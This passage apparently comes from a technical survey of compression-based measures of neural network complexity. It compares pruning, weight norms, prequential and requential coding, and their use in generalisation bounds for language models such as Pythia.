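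Bakhtiarifard and colleagues report that the complexity of Pythia-1B falls during training, whereas Urdshals and colleagues report that Pythia models become harder to compress and that their estimated $\lambda$ generally rises. These results probably conflict because the two methods treat noise differently. Random initial weights have no pattern, so a complexity measure based on patterns in the weights starts at its maximum. But an untrained language model predicts little better than one whose weights are all zero, so a procedure that only has to preserve the loss can compress it to almost nothing. Training adds patterns to the weights, which lowers the first measure, and information that the predictions depend on, which raises the second. A claim that training makes a network "simpler" or "more complex" therefore needs to specify which kind of measure was used.

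### Comparing networks of different sizes

Wider networks often generalise better, although they have more weights. Kuhn and colleagues pruned ResNets of increasing width trained on CIFAR-10 and found that wider networks kept more weights but a smaller share of their original weights. For example, if a network with one million weights keeps 20% of them and one with four million keeps 10%, they keep 200,000 and 400,000 weights respectively. The wider network is then more complex when measured by the number of remaining weights, but simpler when measured by the share. Test error fell with width, so only the share correctly ranked the networks by how well they generalised.

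Across a large set of convolutional networks trained with different settings, those with a smaller share of weights remaining tended to generalise better. This share also correlated well with test loss in a set of networks whose test loss falls, rises, then falls again as width increases. Kuhn and colleagues report that the exact tolerance mattered little, and that prunability predicted generalisation better than measures of how well a network withstands random changes to its weights.

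The theory behind the share is incomplete. They start from a bound for randomly pruned networks in which the penalty depends on

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the share kept and $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. If two networks have very different weights, the one with the smaller share can still have the larger penalty. The bound is also too weak to guarantee anything for many large networks, and Kuhn and colleagues present the experiments as their main evidence.

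A guarantee based on description length depends on the network's absolute compressed size, and wider networks do worse by this measure. Lotfi and colleagues varied the width of their small convolutional network and found that wider versions compressed by a larger factor but were still slightly larger after compression. Their best bound came from a network with only slightly more weights than training images. When they instead added the bits for the network to the bits for correcting its predictions, larger networks did better, so two measures built on the same code can rank widths differently.

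Estimates of $\lambda$ have a similar problem because they are sensitive to settings such as the step size of the random walk. Urdshals and colleagues used smaller steps for larger models, from $10^{-3}$ down to $3\times10^{-6}$, so they focus on comparing each model with itself at different points in training.

The sum of the squared weights is also a popular measure of complexity, and it requires no compression. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, gives it some theoretical support with a theorem about transformers that apply the same block repeatedly and whose weights can take only a fixed set of values. For a function with Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the smallest possible sum of squared weights, in units of the smallest nonzero square, approaches $K/\log_2 K$ as $K$ grows. A network with $N$ nonzero weights takes about $N\log_2N$ bits to describe, because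 each weight's position takes about $\log_2N$ bits and its value takes only a few. The positions hold much of the information, as they do in a heavily quantised deep compression file.

This result applies to the network with the smallest weights that can compute a given function, which training may not find. In many ordinary networks, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves every prediction the same but changes the sum of the squared weights. Liu and colleagues found that this sum had a complicated relationship with test loss in their grokking tasks, whereas their count of linear functions was almost linearly related to the loss.

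### Rankings that survive a change of compressor

The ranking of datasets by compressed network size is unreliable. When Lotfi and colleagues compressed networks by pruning, the order from smallest to largest was FashionMNIST, SVHN, MNIST, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10. With random subspaces it was MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN, CIFAR-100. Four of the ten pairs changed order. Both methods gave smaller sizes for MNIST and FashionMNIST than for either CIFAR dataset, but the order of the two CIFAR datasets reversed. Some of the difference arises because Lotfi and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best bound and accepted different training errors instead of setting a common tolerance.

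The difference between networks that memorise and networks that generalise is much more robust. Networks that fit random labels did worse under both pruning and random subspaces, and by the counting argument, no other compressor can make them small. The fall in complexity during grokking also appears with several unrelated measures, provided they discount the noise in the weights. For a single Pythia model at different stages of training, rounding, factorisation and noise scaled to the size of the weights mostly give the same order, but the measure of bit patterns reverses it.

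Rankings of networks with different widths depend more on whether one measures compressed size in absolute terms or as a share of the original than on which compressor one uses. Comparisons are therefore safest between networks with the same architecture, at several tolerances, and with at least two compressors that exploit different kinds of structure.

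## Describing a network by its training instead of its weights

Measuring a network's complexity by encoding its weights tends to make larger networks appear more complex, although they often generalise better. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their random-subspace method and suggest that a better compressor might reverse the ranking.

Compressing a network's weights directly can give a far longer description than necessary. Suppose a language model with a billion weights starts from random values and trains on only 1,000 tokens of text. Anyone with the training program, the random seed and the text can reproduce the weights exactly by repeating the training. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the text takes about 15,600 bits, or 2 KB, while storing the weights at 4 bits each takes 500 MB. Pruning and quantisation will not produce the short description. *Requential Coding* explains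 that the weights of such a model are typically neither sparse nor confined to a few directions, and that rounding them too coarsely changes the outputs.

### Prequential coding

The short description in this example consists mainly of the training data, which the network can help to compress. Prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential") builds on an approach that the statistician Philip Dawid set out in 1984. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first example using the network's current predictions, so an outcome with probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. The receiver decodes it, both sides train on it in exactly the same way, and they move on to the next example. At the end the receiver has the data and the trained network, although the sender has not transmitted any weights.

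If $P_t$ is the network after $t$ training steps and $X_t$ is the next batch of data, the total length is

$$L_{\text{preq}}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log_2\frac{1}{P_t(X_t)}.$$

Each term in the sum is the training loss on a batch just before the network trains on it, so the sum is the area under the training loss curve. Suppose that, as it learns, a network assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8 to the correct labels of four digits. The labels then take 3.3, 2, 1 and 0.3 bits, or 6.6 bits in all, compared with 13.3 for storing them directly.

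The sender encodes each label before the network trains on it, so memorising examples does not shorten the code. Training saves bits only if it improves predictions on later examples. Random labels therefore take as many bits to send as to store directly, even if the network later memorises every one.

### Comparison with codes for weights

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) uses several codes to send the training labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10 to someone who already has the images. Three of the weight codes in the table leave out the bits needed to correct the network's predictions, so their true totals are higher. The "noisy weights" code is a later version of Hinton and van Camp's.

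| Code | MNIST, kilobits | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10, kilobits | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels stored directly | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Weights at 32 bits | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Random subspace, 32 bits per number | over 9.28 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Noisy weights | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
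| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The prequential code was the shortest on both datasets, and its networks were the most accurate or tied for the most accurate. The noisy-weights code did worse even though training directly minimises its length, and Blier and Ollivier could not explain why.

The MNIST figure for compressed weights seems too high. The network's accuracy and uncompressed size match those of LeNet-300-100, which deep compression reduced to 27 KB, or about 216 kilobits. That is still more than the labels themselves take. Codes for weights have also improved since 2018. Lotfi and colleagues later encoded a CIFAR-10 network and its corrections in 8.6 KiB, or about 70 kilobits, which is about 1.5 times as long as the prequential code.

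Prequential coding uses many bits per label at the start, when the network has seen little data and may overfit. On CIFAR-10, the best network predicted new labels better than guessing after 1,000 images, but the total code was longer than the directly stored labels until about 5,000. Switching networks as the data accumulate, for example from a small one to a large one, shortens the early part of the code.

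Although the code is short, it cannot directly replace the file size in Zhou and colleagues' bound. The bound requires a code fixed before anyone sees the data, but this code describes the network only to someone who already has the training images. Language models do not have this problem because their code transmits the whole text.

### The cost of randomness

For text, however, most of the code may have nothing to do with what the model learned. If the data come from a source $P^*$, the expected length is

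$$\mathbb E[L_{\text{preq}}]=\sum_{t}H(X_t)+\sum_{t}\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}(P^*,P_t)\big],$$

with the Kullback–Leibler divergence now in bits. The first sum is the entropy of the data, which even a perfect model has to pay. A record of a million fair coin tosses takes a million bits, although a model trained on it learns nothing. For a language model with 100 million weights trained on 2 billion tokens, an average of 4 bits per token would make the code 8 billion bits long. The weights at 32 bits each take only 3.2 billion.

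The second sum measures how far the model still is from the source. It too is larger than it needs to be, because the model can learn only a little from each batch, but the code length includes the whole remaining distance at every step.

### Subtracting the cost of the data

A common remedy is to subtract the bits that the final model $P_T$ would need for the same data:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{P_t(X_t)}-\log_2\frac{1}{P_T(X_t)}\right).$$

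*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the area between the loss curve and the final loss as the description length of the final model. This area is zero for coin tosses because they contain nothing to learn.

Finzi and colleagues applied the subtraction to the Pythia models alongside their 4-bit bounds. If the loss falls in proportion to $D^{-\beta}$ as the number of training tokens $D$ grows, the area above the final loss grows in proportion to $D^{1-\beta}$. They take $\beta=0.37$ from earlier work, so training on a hundred times as much text should put only about 18 times as much information into the model. From the measured curves, they obtained roughly $6\times10^5\sqrt N$ bits for a model with $N$ weights. This is larger than the 4-bit size of every Pythia model they tested, but the formula implies that it falls below 4 bits per weight at about 22 billion weights,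 which is within their own estimates of 20 to 30 billion.

These numbers are not the lengths of a valid code, because nobody could rebuild the model from that many bits. The receiver gets the model by decoding the training data, which takes the full prequential code. The subtraction is based on an identity for Kolmogorov complexity. Up to small terms, the complexity of a model equals that of the model and data together minus that of the data given the model. But *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the measured code lengths are only upper bounds on these two complexities, so their difference need not be an upper bound on the model's complexity. For example, if the true values are 100 and 80 bits, the model's complexity is 20 bits, but codes of 105 and 98 bits would give an estimate of 7.

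*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that this kind of excess over the final model is an upper bound on a description length for the trained weights. That length is measured against the distribution of weights that the training algorithm induces on the given inputs. Because this distribution depends on the training inputs, the theorem does not supply a code fixed in advance, which the earlier guarantees need.

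The result also depends on which final loss one subtracts. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use the loss on test data to measure only the learning from fine-tuning that carries over to new examples. If a network ends up memorising 1,000 random digit labels, which take about 3,300 bits to encode, its final training loss is near zero, so subtracting that loss leaves all 3,300 bits of memorised information. Its predictions on new examples are no better than chance, so subtracting the test loss leaves nothing, or a negative number if those predictions are confident.

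### Requential coding step by step

Requential coding encodes a model called the student, which trains on text it has generated itself. A second model, the teacher, has usually trained on real data and selects which of the student's samples to use for training. Because the code does not reproduce the real training data, its length does not include the entropy of that data.

1. The sender and receiver build the same untrained student from a shared seed. Only the sender has the teacher.
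2. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches. Both sides can produce the same list because they share a random-number generator.
3. The sender uses the teacher to pick one candidate, following a rule that makes the chosen batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution.
4. The sender records the number of that candidate and nothing else.
5. The receiver regenerates the candidate from its number. Both copies of the student train on it, and the process starts again from step 2.

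The simplest rule for step 3 is rejection sampling. Let $P$ be the student's distribution, $Q$ the teacher's, and $R$ the largest value of $Q(y)/P(y)$. The sender goes through the list and accepts candidate $y$ with probability

$$\frac{Q(y)}{R\,P(y)}.$$

Suppose the student gives the symbols A and B a probability of 1/2 each, while the teacher gives A 3/4 and B 1/4. Then $R$ is 1.5, and the sender accepts every A but only a third of the Bs. Three quarters of the accepted symbols are therefore A, which matches the teacher's distribution even though all the symbols were drawn from the student's.

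More efficient rules bring the expected length of the whole code down to at most

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(Q_t,P_t)+2\log_2\!\big(1+\mathrm{KL}(Q_t,P_t)\big)+5.21\Big]\ \text{bits}.$$

For a batch of 1,000 symbols from the example, the divergence is 189 bits and the other two terms add 20, so the message takes about 209 bits. Encoding one particular batch with the student's predictions would take 1,000 bits. The message is shorter because the sender doesn't have to specify a particular batch, only one that is typical of the teacher's output. For fair coin tosses, the student's predictions match the teacher's from the start, so each message takes only a few bits, however large the batch.

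A good teacher disagrees little with the student, because disagreement lengthens the code, but is far enough ahead for the student to learn from it. Qiu and colleagues give the teacher the same architecture and starting weights as the student, and train it on real data. They average the teacher's weights over recent steps to remove random movements that would otherwise lengthen the student's code. From time to time, they also reset the teacher to a copy of the student, then train it on real data until it recovers its earlier loss. This usually gives an equally good teacher that disagrees less with the student. The student isn't trained in the meantime, so the reset adds nothing to its code.

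They find the length of the code by drawing each batch directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences. This has the same effect on the student as searching through candidates, so no search is needed. It takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. An actual code could be longer than expected by chance, but for a model with 100 million weights they estimate a deviation of less than 1%, with 99% probability.

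### Shorter codes for larger models

Qiu and colleagues first compared the codes on three datasets: web text split into characters, web text split into GPT-2's tokens, and small greyscale images predicted pixel by pixel. The models had about 100 million weights and trained on 2 billion tokens. The requential code was 10 to 100 times shorter per token than the prequential one. On all three datasets it took less than 50 MB, the size of the weights at 4 bits each. The prequential code was larger than the weights at 32 bits each. Even the invalid subtraction gave a higher figure than the requential code.

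*From Entropy to Epiplexity* also compares the subtraction with requential coding. The subtraction typically gives a figure several times larger, but the two methods rank similar datasets in much the same order. Finzi and colleagues therefore recommend the subtraction for rough comparisons when a loss curve is already available.

For language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the requential code takes about 1 bit per weight. The number of bits per weight falls as the models grow, roughly as a power law once the smallest models are excluded. A method that stores at least one bit for every weight could not show this decline.

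Larger models also had shorter codes in absolute terms when Qiu and colleagues compared models at equal loss. They counted the bits each model needed to reach the smallest model's final loss. On web text split into GPT-2's tokens, the code became shorter as the number of weights rose about a hundredfold, up to a billion. Lotfi and colleagues had found the opposite trend with random subspaces. Larger models learn more from each token, so they need fewer batches, and therefore fewer bits, to reach the same loss.

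Among groups of one to eight models whose predictions were averaged, larger groups also reached a given loss with fewer bits, even though eight models have eight times as many weights as one. The models in each group started from different random weights but trained on the same batches, so a single set of messages described the whole group.

Part of this advantage comes from computation that the code length does not count, since rebuilding a larger model means training it. Qiu and colleagues suggest that small models might compress further if a larger model helped to encode their training data. The measured lengths are upper bounds on complexity, so they show that large models can have short descriptions, but they do not show that small models of equal loss are more complex.

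### Tighter guarantees for language models

The requential code depends on a seed and a training procedure that the sender and receiver can fix in advance, so its length can be used directly in the bound that Finzi and colleagues derived for compute-optimal models. With GPT-2's vocabulary and 20 training tokens per weight, the calculated sizes of the bound's two main terms are as follows. The smaller term for the variation of the loss is left out.

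| Bits per weight | $C$ | $C\ln V$ | $\sqrt{2C}$ | Sum, nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.139 | 1.50 | 0.53 | 2.03 |
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

Qiu and colleagues compared the requential bound with an idealised form of the earlier bounds, in which the GPTQ models store every weight in 4 bits and lose no accuracy. The requential bound was still lower for compute-optimal models. It also improved with model size, partly because its penalty shrank, whereas storing 4 bits per weight keeps the main terms of the penalty constant.

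On web text split into characters from a set of 96, the guaranteed gap fell to 0.26 nats per character for a model with 247 million weights. The formula implies that this corresponds to a code of roughly half a bit per weight. If the power law continues, the guaranteed gap will approach zero as models grow. Finzi and colleagues had predicted something similar from the subtraction, but a valid code now supports the prediction over the range of sizes tested.

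With the data fixed at 2 billion characters of text, the bound also improved from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. The 4-bit bound was competitive only for the smallest models, because its penalty rises with every weight added.

Like the earlier token-level bounds, these guarantees cover only new tokens in contexts taken from the training text. They also apply to the student rather than the teacher, which is the model that trained on the real data.

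### Learnable information in data

Because the code ignores unpredictable detail, its length can also measure how much a model can learn from a dataset. Qiu and colleagues trained models on 5 billion tokens of various kinds. Random strings and repeated strings both led to very short codes, images to longer ones and text to the longest. The prequential code gave similar lengths for random strings, images and text, because the entropy of the data made up most of the length in all three cases.

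*From Entropy to Epiplexity* calls this learnable part epiplexity and defines it as the length of the model in the shortest two-part description of the data that a given amount of computation allows. One test used cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Models had to predict the row after 48 steps. They learned to do this quickly under rule 15 and made no progress under rule 30, so both had low epiplexity. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, and epiplexity was high. The three rules are almost equally short to write down, so the length of the program that generated the data would not have revealed this difference.

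### Limits of requential coding

Requential coding gives an exact description of the student only. To measure an existing model, one has to use it as the teacher and train a student to imitate it. The student is then a lossy copy, much as a pruned network is. The method also needs a complete training run, whereas one can quantise finished weights directly. If the teacher's intermediate versions are available, the extra computation is only about a third of ordinary training, but in practice generating text token by token is slow. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* puts requential coding's total running time at 2 to 10 times that of prequential coding. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method naturally provides a signal that takes little computation for each batch, so both are hard to use as training objectives.

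Sending a model this way is impractical because the number of candidates the sender must examine grows exponentially with the divergence. At one bit per weight and 20 tokens per weight, the divergence averages 0.05 bits per token, or about 26,000 bits for a batch of 524,288 tokens. The search would then involve around $2^{26{,}000}$ candidates. Splitting the batch into blocks of 400 tokens reduces the search to about a million candidates per block. But each 20-bit block then needs up to 14 bits of overhead, and encoding would still take an estimated 700,000 times the computation of ordinary training. Decoding takes only about as much computation as training the student once. The existence of the short code is enough for a guarantee on test error, but an engineer who wants a smaller file still has to prune or quantise.

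The code also never gets shorter during training. If a model learns something from early batches and later forgets it, the messages it learned from still count towards the code's length, although the final weights no longer contain that information. Qiu and colleagues regard this as a promising place to look for a shorter code.

It also affects one of their experiments, in which a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but after about one pass the code grew fast enough to make the bound worse. They interpret this as a prediction that the gap between training and test loss gradually widens as the model memorises its data. But a code that can only grow will eventually worsen the bound whenever the training loss stops improving, even if the model is only replacing old information with new. The turning point in the bound is therefore weaker evidence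 of memorisation than a measured rise in test loss would be.
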